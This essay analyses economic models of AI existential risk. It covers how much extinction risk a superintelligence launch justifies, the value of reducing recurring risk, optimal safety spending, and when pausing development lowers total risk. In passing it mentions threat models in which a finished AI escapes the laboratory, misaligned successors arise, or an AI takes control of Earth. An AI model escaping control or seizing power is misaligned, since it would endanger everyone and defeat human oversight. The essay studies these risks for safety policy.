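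Most of this increase follows from the formula for the value of a steady benefit, u/(r + λ), with the death rate in place of λ. Jones assumes a discount rate of 1 percent after allowing for births. A benefit of 1 per year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 at the old death rate of 1 percent and 1/0.015 = 67 at the new rate of 0.5 percent. Society could take a 25 percent risk of losing everything and still come out even, before counting any gain in consumption. When γ is above 1, extra consumption soon adds little utility, but extra years of life do not lose value in this way.

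Bostrom goes further in the same direction with a calculation that leaves consumption out. In his go/no-go model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

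(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent figure also depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40-year life is worth 1/(0.03 + 0.025) = 18.2 and the 1,400-year life 1/(0.03 + 0.0007) = 32.6, so the threshold falls to 44 percent. Bostrom's own tables agree. At that discount rate, if safety never improves, they recommend launching at a 20 percent risk and never launching at a 50 percent risk. (When safety does improve over time, many of his models recommend a delay.)

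With discounting, old and young people also have different interests. At a 3 percent discount rate, someone with a life expectancy of five years would accept a risk of up to 87 percent, while someone with sixty years left would accept only up to 34 percent. Without discounting, both would accept more than 95 percent.

Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, even with a bonus year added to the prize. His later models therefore give extra years a declining value, using a risk aversion of 0.26 from health economics research. (This applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's γ.) Someone with that risk aversion would want about a 60 percent chance of winning before betting their remaining years to double them. But 1,400 years is so much more than a doubling that, without discounting, the go/no-go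 threshold falls only to about 93 percent.

### Existing people and future people

Bostrom considers only people now alive, which is a person-affecting standard. An impersonal standard also counts everyone who might live later. The choice matters because extinction would deprive living people of an average of 40 years each and also prevent all later generations from existing.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how the two standards treat extinction differently. Suppose each year a person has a chance m of dying individually and humanity has a chance λ of going extinct. A selfish person discounts the future at about m + λ and has no reason to care which of the two kills them. Someone who values a family line in which births exactly replace deaths discounts at λ alone, because the line survives individual deaths but not extinction.

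In a hypothetical case where m is 1 percent a year and the extinction risk λ is halved from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the value of a benefit of 1 per year rises by about 9 percent for the selfish person, from 83 to 91. For the person who values the family line, it doubles from 500 to 1,000.

An impersonal standard can permit some gambles. If the future is very long and all generations count equally, humanity's chance of surviving in the long run matters most. Suppose that this chance is 60 percent without superintelligence and 90 percent after a successful launch. A launch risk of up to one third would then be acceptable, since two thirds of 90 percent is 60 percent. If the chance without superintelligence were 89 percent, the limit would fall to about 1 percent. These percentages are invented too, but they show that someone who takes the impersonal view needs to estimate the danger in a world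 without superintelligence.

They also assume that the alternative is never to launch. When delay can make the launch safer, the impersonal standard favors waiting far more strongly, because a few decades are a tiny part of a long future. Bostrom acknowledges this, citing his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be best by that standard if they lower existential risk.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and AI that brings infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. His planner adds up the utility of everyone alive and holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate permanently raises population growth. Someone who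 thinks that extra people make the world better may accept this result, but someone who cares about humanity's survival and not its size has no reason to.

Another difficulty is that Bostrom, in a footnote, allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years is as good as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would regard the first launch as an atrocity, since it is certain to kill nearly eight billion people. Yet the second seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the first leaves some 240 million survivors who could rebuild. Jones's planner also treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. Jones notes that many people would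 disagree, which could justify lower thresholds.

Bostrom replies that the go/no-go model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, but not whether the risk is acceptable. He also argues that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that it would leave victims and survivors with very unequal fates. The first reply is fair, but the second is less convincing. Launching superintelligence at known odds is also a deliberate act, and extinction would avoid that inequality only because everyone would die.

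People also want things other than a long life for themselves. Haggstrom guesses that the average person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. He cites no survey, and the risk people would accept could be higher. Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because concern for grandchildren is a reason to prefer a later launch and concern for grandparents is a reason to prefer an earlier one. This covers only living relatives, and leaves out a parent's hope for grandchildren not yet born and the wish that the world should not end.

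Bostrom doesn't deny that people have such wishes. He replies that the person-affecting standard is only one part of a reasonable moral view, that he doesn't endorse this standard on its own, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also argues that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. That is true, but a government that spends little on the distant future may still care about extinction. Bostrom originally planned to analyze the impersonal standard as well, but says that this work may never be done. Haggstrom holds him responsible for prioritizing the person-affecting analysis, since policymakers could act on it without the other.

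### Taking the same bet again

A series of gambles can be ruinous even if each one is favorable. If a bet doubles a person's stake with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise takes all of it, each dollar staked has an expected value of $1.20. A person who starts with $1 and stakes everything in each round has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left after 20 rounds. The expected value is still about $38, because someone who wins every round has more than $1 million. While any money remains, betting again has a higher expected value than stopping, but a person who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

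The same thing happens in Jones's first model if utility is simply proportional to consumption. A year of life is then always worth one year of consumption, so with g/λ at 10, society never has a reason to stop. Expected consumption grows by 9 percent a year, while the survival probability falls toward zero and is below 1 percent after 500 years.

That example uses the same decision rule as the earlier ones and changes only the utility function. With logarithmic utility, society stops before the total risk reaches 63 percent, and with γ = 2 it stops before 6 percent. The ruin is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the assumed utilities rather than the rule of maximizing expected value. Someone who would refuse the 20th bet doesn't value the second million as much as the first, so a calculation that assumes they do is wrong about their preferences.

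Logarithmic utility doesn't solve the problem, because it has no upper limit and a large enough prize can still make the bets attractive. In Jones's second model, if γ is 1 or less and AI delivers infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and sides with the many economists who set γ above 1. Utility then has an upper limit, so prizes cannot keep doubling in value and the bets eventually stop being attractive. But a planner close to that limit will refuse tiny risks even for enormous gains, as Growiec and Prettner's planner does with γ = 2.

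This solution is harder to accept for someone who believes, on the impersonal standard, that twice as many good lives are always twice as valuable, because their utilities have no upper bound. They must accept a series of bets that almost certainly ends in extinction, stop using expected value to make decisions, or give up their view about the value of lives.

A fixed risk limit for each decision can cause a similar problem even when utility has a ceiling. Jones's 4.9 percent threshold applies to a single decision to adopt AI. If a government approved ten successive generations of AI, each with a 4.9 percent risk, the total risk would be about 40 percent. The model does not support reusing the same limit, because the threshold falls as people get richer and the value of life rises. Once consumption has doubled, the threshold for the next such gamble is about 2.4 percent.

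## What it is worth to reduce a risk that will return

People can pay to reduce risks as well as decide which ones to accept. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that, contrary to intuition, reducing the risk of extinction is often worth less when the risk is higher, because a world that is very dangerous now may be just as dangerous after it survives this century.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same extinction risk R and the same value v. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century contributes (1 − R)v, the next one (1 − R)²v, and so on. The sum is

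v(1 − R)/R.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves every later risk as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × R. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − R)/R for everything afterwards, which comes to v/R. The gain is therefore

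f × R × v/R = f × v.

Removing existential risk for one century adds the same value whether the risk is large or small. If the risk is 20 percent per century, removing it for one century raises the expected value of the future from four centuries to five. If the risk is 1 percent, the value rises from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because a larger risk, when it returns, leaves less of a future to save.

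The case for reducing risk is even weaker for pessimists if the same effort removes a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one point is worth half a century when R is 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century when R is 20 percent.

By the same arithmetic, if AI carried a constant risk of 1 percent a month forever, the future would be worth 99 months, and one perfectly safe month would add one more. A lasting reduction in risk is worth much more. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every period adds v/R × f/(1 − f). If a month of safety research permanently removed 8.3 percent of the risk, as Gan assumes, it would add about nine months.

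Thorstad challenges the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, which its defenders often combine with high estimates of the risk. He tries several assumptions that might reconcile the two. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, counting from the present, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. The same proportional cut would be worth about 50,000 times the present century if the risk were 0.2 percent, so the faster value grows, the more a high estimate of risk weakens the argument. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting a 20 percent risk by nine tenths in every century adds only 45 centuries' worth of value.

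*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that a widely used figure of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should give the lower one more weight, since most of the expected future comes from the case where the risk is low. A lower rate raises the value of removing a percentage point of risk, but not the value of removing a given fraction f of this century's risk, which is f × v at any constant rate.

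### If the danger ends

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth the century itself plus an expected 999 more, or 1,000 centuries in all. The 20 percent risk reduces that value to 800 centuries, so removing it adds 200.

This is the time of perils hypothesis. Under it, a high present risk is a reason for more effort, since removing twice the risk gains twice as much. But the dangerous period has to be short, because if it lasts N centuries, humanity must still survive the other N − 1 after this century's risk is removed. The table applies Thorstad's formula to removing a 20 percent risk for one century, with the gain measured in centuries of value.

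| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent daily risk of death. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life if they survive, so it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do about today's risk, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

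Someone who values all future centuries equally and believes that risk is high now, then, has reason to support very large efforts to reduce it only if they also believe it will soon be low. But even modest confidence that risk will soon be low makes reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to the one-century version with a later risk of 0.1 percent, and a 90 percent chance to a permanent risk of 20 percent. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1, or about 21 centuries.

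Even that 10 percent needs some support. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are weak. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI that could take control of Earth. Greater political unity might help, but some countries already contain more than 5 percent of the world's people. Merging all countries into one state would therefore make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to the governments of those large countries.

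### Richer and safer

Thorstad counts an economic argument among the best. Since the value of a year of life rises with wealth, richer societies should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why pollution may rise as a poor country develops and fall once it is rich, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate first rises and then falls as technology advances.

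In their model, technology A sets the highest level of consumption that society could reach. Society keeps a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production methods, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. Actual consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard rate is

λ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant. They impose three conditions:

- α > 0, so technology is more dangerous the further it advances, if x stays the same.
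- β > α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all further growth on safety can lower the hazard rate.
- β > 1, so each further sacrifice of consumption buys less safety than the one before.

A planner then chooses x at each date to maximize expected utility, discounted at a rate r. While society is poor, the planner sets x = 1, spends nothing on safety, and lets the hazard rate rise with technology. Later the planner starts to cut x. From then on, giving up another 1 percent of consumption must cost as much utility as it saves by making catastrophe less likely. If V is the expected value of civilization's future, this means

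λ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V).

Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on relative risk aversion, γ. With γ above 1, utility has an upper limit, so V levels off while C keeps growing, and the hazard rate λ falls toward zero fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard H finite. With γ = 1, λ falls only in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ below 1, the planner can always get much more utility from more consumption, so V grows as fast as the numerator, λ settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is also eventually certain.

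The paper's simulation assumes γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and technology that grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks roughly 25 years from now. Under the paper's long-run formula, it then falls by only 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year and nothing else changed, halving would take about 12 years, still far longer than the 18 months of the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario. Wealth may eventually make humanity safe, but it would come too late to help much with a danger that peaks within so short a period.

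*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this wealth effect consistent with the data, including data on how much health care people consume. But someone who buys health care gets most of the benefit, while existential safety protects everyone regardless of who pays. The data are therefore better evidence of what people want than of what governments will provide.

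Thorstad objects to an early version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. In that version, the hazard rate rose with the output of consumer goods and fell with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad replies that pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pandemics, and that these dangers come from advances in technology, not consumption. Since technology is an input to both sectors in that model, a result about consumption need not hold for technology.

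Ord also doubts that moving workers and researchers into safety always reduces risk. Protecting Earth from a large asteroid would require a way to deflect it, but people could use the same method to send asteroids toward Earth, and he considers this the greater danger. Finally, the model assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but each country would rather let others pay for global safety, and elections reward short-term results.

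In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to this criticism. It answers the point about consumption, because A now raises the hazard rate directly. The doubt about whether safety can be bought remains, because the model assumes that it can by setting β > α. They defend the assumption by noting that if it were false, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, so the speed of growth would not affect long-run survival. That is a reason to concentrate on the case where safety is possible, but it is not evidence that we are in that case.

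They largely concede the point on optimal policy. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional standards. Competition makes this worse. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, one contributor objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

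### AI as the end of the danger

Thorstad sets aside another argument, that AI itself might end the time of perils, because he considers it too large for his paper. In the version he cites from Bostrom, a single entity uses advanced AI to take charge of civilization and manage all existential risks. If this happened soon after the first superintelligence, the dangerous period could last years instead of centuries. Unlike the wealth effect, this argument fits the timescale on which many people expect the danger from AI.

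For AI to provide lasting safety from existential catastrophe, it has to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers or humanity intended, and it has to stay aligned as it builds its successors. It also has to be able to stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe, including by building a misaligned AI later. If there are several powerful AI systems, they would have to cooperate well enough to do the job of one. Whoever controls such a system also has to refrain from using it to permanently destroy humanity's prospects, since a lasting tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

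The protection must also be extremely reliable. In the one-century example, removing today's risk is worth 200 centuries because the later risk is only 0.1 percent a century. If alignment solves most of the problem but leaves a risk of 1 percent a century, removing today's risk is worth only 20 centuries. A system with a 99 percent chance of resisting misuse and corruption for a hundred years would be a remarkable achievement, but humanity would still last only about 10,000 years on average.

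The kind of safety work people do therefore matters. Getting one model through its release without disaster is worth little if its successors are just as dangerous. A method that keeps working as AI systems improve could help bring about later safety, and the value of surviving today depends on that safety.

### What living people should pay

People have reason to reduce risk even if they place no value on a long future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much people who care only about their own lives should pay to make it safer. At the usual value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality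 risk of about 0.3 percent.

What people should actually spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice in the model satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × p × L.

Here p is the extinction risk that remains, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If η is 0.01, p is 1 percent and L is 180, which Jones considers cautious values, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

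The full model assumes that people face a single extinction risk ten years from now. The main case assumes that the risk is 1 percent without safety spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

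| Change from the main case | Best annual spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
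| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |

Optimal spending in the model is highest when safety work is moderately productive. If the work is very productive, a smaller budget removes most of the removable risk, and if it is unproductive enough, the best budget is zero. When a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk, optimal spending is 7.2 percent of GDP. By Jones's formula, it drops abruptly to zero once a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent. Nobody has tried safety research on anything like this scale, so no one knows whether the real figure is above or below that threshold.

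To allow for such uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs that recommended no spending fell to 13 percent. The higher range is hardly extreme, since the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

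Jones's model assumes a time of perils that lasts one period, so the risk occurs once and never returns. This assumption matters little for selfish people. Someone with 30 years left after the first danger has passed would lose only about 1 percent of those expected years if a 1 percent risk returned every decade. Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be worth its cost for the sake of living people alone. His argument has more force when people also value later generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises Jones's main estimate from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, but that generation can enjoy long and prosperous lives only if humanity also survives the risks that come later.

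## When a month of delay lowers total risk

Money and time can both reduce the risk from AI, but a delay lowers total risk only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than the danger people face while they wait.

### A single launch date

In the simplest case there is one launch, and the only decision is when it should happen. Damon Binder proposed a minimal model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom summarizes. Until the launch, background risk threatens humanity at a hazard rate of m a year. The launch itself causes an existential catastrophe with probability p, and safety work makes p fall at a rate of s a year. A successful launch also ends the background risk. Launching after t years therefore turns out well with probability

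e^(−mt) × (1 − p), where p = p₀ × e^(−st).

A further year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion of about m and raises the second by a proportion of about s × p/(1 − p). Waiting helps as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The gain shrinks as p falls, and the two are equal when

p* = m/(m + s).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launch risk p is 20 percent today and falls at a rate s of 20 percent a year. Waiting initially raises the chance of a successful launch at a rate of 0.2 × 0.2/0.8, or 5 percent a year. If the background risk m is 1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk has fallen to 0.01/0.21, or 4.8 percent. That takes about 7 years and raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 89 percent. If m is 2.5 percent a year, it is best to launch after about 3 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 11 percent, and the chance of a good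 outcome rises only to 83 percent.

The choice of m depends on whose survival counts. A rate of 2.5 percent a year is roughly the ordinary risk of death for someone with 40 years left to live, so it suits a person who wants to live to see the launch. Humanity as a whole faces a much lower background risk. At 0.1 percent a year, the best launch risk in this example is 0.5 percent and the best delay is more than 18 years. A government that expects to lose a war soon might set m far higher than 2.5 percent, and would then want to launch at once.

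### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom's main timing model has the same structure but counts expected years of life. People still die after a successful launch, though rarely, so a delay costs them only the difference between the two death rates. If m₁ is the death rate afterwards, the best launch risk becomes (m − m₁)/(m + s). He assumes that m is 2.5 percent a year and m₁ is 0.07 percent, with no discounting. These are some of the best delays in Bostrom's results:

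| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it only to 49.5 percent, which is too little to make up for the people who die in that year. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it drops to 1 percent in less than two years, and further delay can reduce it only slightly. The longest delays are justified when progress is slow but still reduces risk enough each year to outweigh the deaths that occur during the wait.

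Discounting lengthens many of these delays because it reduces the value of a very long life. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best delay for someone facing a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year rises from zero to 29 years. The delays in the rows with fast progress hardly change. A better life after the launch shortens the best delay. At the same discount rate, if life became twice as good, the best delay for a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would drop from 11.3 to 6.7 years.

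Even an infinitely good life after launch would not always justify launching now, because a better future also makes it more worthwhile to wait for a safer launch. In this infinite case, it is best to launch once the launch risk has fallen to (m + r)/(m + r + s). With the same discount rate and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this is about 34 percent.

Bostrom describes most of the best delays as modest, but the risk remaining at launch can still be large. In the version with discounting, a better life and some risk aversion, a planner who starts with an 80 percent risk and reduces it by 10 percent a year waits 12.5 years, then launches with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-run survival, and put background risk at 0.1 percent a year, would use Binder's condition and keep waiting until the launch risk was about 0.9 percent,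 which would take another 30 years at the same rate of progress.

### Research on the finished system

Safety research probably does not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides it into phases, separated by the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately does not define precisely. In Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and try to develop methods that will carry over to AGI. In Phase 2, they can test the real system in restricted environments, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their work.

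He expects this to produce a burst of progress that fades as researchers solve the easier problems. In several of his scenarios, the launch risk falls at these assumed rates:

- **Phase 1:** 5 percent a year, for up to 20 years.
- **Phase 2a:** 70 percent a year, for 0.3 years.
- **Phase 2b:** 25 percent a year, for one year.
- **Phase 2c:** 5 percent a year, for five years.
- **Phase 2d:** 2 percent a year from then on.

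Launch risk falls by about 48 percent in the first 1.3 years of Phase 2, compared with about 6 percent over the same length of time in Phase 1. The case for a late pause rests entirely on this difference, which follows from the rates.

If AGI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. Many of the best pauses across Bostrom's scenarios last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. Nobody knows when, or whether, progress would slow this way, so the precise lengths shouldn't be taken as estimates.

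If developers can also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, shortening it is often best. With AGI five years away by default and an initial risk of 20 percent, the best choice is to skip Phase 1 entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping Phase 1 gives up five years of research that would have removed 23 percent of the risk, but fewer people die before the launch.

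Clark, in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, notes that critics might compare this advice to telling someone to catch a falling knife. Pausing too soon wastes the opportunity, but waiting too long may mean the pause never happens. Bostrom gives this problem some weight, warning that people who see an early pause achieve nothing may refuse a later one that would have helped. He also warns that dangerous applications of nearly finished AI could raise the death rate during a late pause. Assuming AGI is already available and the risk is 20 percent, doubling the death rate to 5 percent a year would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

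But in all these models, the risk of an AI catastrophe arises only at launch, and the finished system is harmless while researchers study it in the laboratory. If it could escape, or if employees already used it widely inside the company, the pause itself would be dangerous.

### The value of a pause during development

Gan's model includes this danger. It covers the takeoff period, the stretch of development that takes 18 months at full speed in the AI Futures Project's example. Capability A rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At every moment, the hazard rate is

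λ = [h(A) + k(A) × dA/dt] × e^(−S).

The brackets contain the state and step hazards, and the last factor is the protection that safety knowledge provides. An increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard rate, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. A month of safety research adds 0.086 to S, which corresponds to the assumed 8.3 percent cut in later hazard.

Gan chose that figure so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the total risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment of the risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Because Gan built this reduction into the model, the model is not evidence that pauses work, but it is useful for calculating how the value of a pause depends on its date if safety research is roughly this productive.

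Suppose a laboratory stops capability research for a short time, continues its safety research, and then resumes exactly the path it was on. During the pause only the state hazard remains, at w = h(A) × e^(−S) a month. The research adds σ to safety knowledge each month, which removes a fraction σ of all the hazard still ahead. The net reduction in H per month of pause is

σ × (hazard still ahead) − w.

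At the start of the takeoff period, the remaining hazard is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. The first month of delay therefore lowers total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

During a longer pause, w falls as knowledge accumulates, so 12 months add as much hazard as 7.5 months would at the initial rate. The table uses Gan's equations and assumptions to compare a 12-month pause at the start with one at month 17, a month before full-speed development would end.

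| | Pause at the start | Pause at month 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard still ahead | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| State hazard per month when the pause begins | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Hazard endured during the pause | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| Later hazard removed | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Total H, compared with 1.39 at full speed | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| Probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% | 40% | 90% |

The late pause fails because the laboratory keeps a very dangerous model for a year to make only one more month of development safer. By then, more than half of the total risk has already been taken, and new knowledge cannot reduce it.

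In Gan's scenario, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9, when about two thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead. The date depends on how the laboratory uses the computing power freed by the pause. If all of it goes to customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, and the date is earlier, at month 14.8. If it goes to safety research, the date is later, at month 16.7.

In the second case, safety research's share of computing power rises from 5 to 55 percent, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power it gets. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By the same equations, the same pause at month 17 would raise the probability to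 81 percent.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A laboratory could also slow its research without pausing it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that cutting capability research's share of computing power from 50 to 25 percent would lengthen the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

Diminishing returns explain part of this. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so half the computing power still gives 71 percent of the speed. If nothing else changed, the same journey would take 18 × √2, or 25.5 months. But computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a slower laboratory reaches each later level of capability with more of it. For a given level of capability, research speed therefore doubles every year. If γ is its growth rate, the arrival date T satisfies

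e^(γT) = 1 + √2 × (e^(18γ) − 1).

The right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59, and something that doubles every year grows 3.59-fold in 22.1 months.

Starting from the full-speed share, slowing research reduces H by about 0.083 per month of delay, while a one-month pause at the start reduces it by 0.117. The pause reduces H more because all of the delay comes early, when waiting adds almost no risk. Slower research spreads the delay over the entire takeoff, including the dangerous months near the end.

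Slowing down can also raise total risk. In an extreme case that Gan describes, all the danger is state hazard, and it is the same at every level of capability. Safety knowledge then depends only on the date, so a slower laboratory has the same hazard rate as a faster one on any given day but faces it for longer.

The calculations above assume that the laboratory resumes at its old pace after a pause. If computing power grows during the pause and the laboratory resumes with the same share of the larger stock, it makes up some of the lost time. A 12-month pause at the start then delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months.

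Such a pause can lower risk even if researchers learn nothing. In Gan's scenario, waiting adds 0.028 to H, but crossing the later, more dangerous levels faster subtracts 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. After month 12.8, a pause without learning raises the risk.

This benefit from catching up requires the step hazard to be proportional to speed (the case ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model). If a rapid advance is disproportionately dangerous, the catch-up could add more risk than it removes. Bostrom lists a rapid catch-up among the ways a pause could backfire, since computing power and better algorithms may accumulate during the pause and cause an explosive advance afterwards.

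### Why Gan and Bostrom disagree

In Gan's analysis, the best time to pause is at the beginning of the takeoff period, while in Bostrom's it is after AGI exists. Gan tests two reasons for waiting to pause: stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge from early models might not fully apply to later ones. The table gives the results for a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

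| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

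Neither change makes much difference alone. Together they shift the best start to month 9.2, about halfway through the 18 months, but by then capability has covered less than a fifth of the distance from 0 to 1, and about 94 percent of the hazard is still ahead.

Bostrom's assumptions are much more favorable to waiting. His rate of safety progress rises more than twentyfold from Phase 1 to Phase 2a, while Gan's productivity only triples. Gan also starts from a much higher rate. Adding 0.086 to S every month reduces later hazard by 64 percent in a year, close to Bostrom's 70 percent for the short burst after AGI arrives. Gan therefore assumes that researchers can progress nearly that fast from the first month of the takeoff period, before the most dangerous systems exist, whereas Bostrom assumes they cannot.

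Part of the disagreement may be about words. Gan's scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering, which some people would already call AGI. If Bostrom's Phase 2 begins at about the same point, both recommend a pause at nearly the same time, and the only difference is that Gan calls it early. They disagree in substance only if Bostrom's pause comes near the end of Gan's takeoff period.

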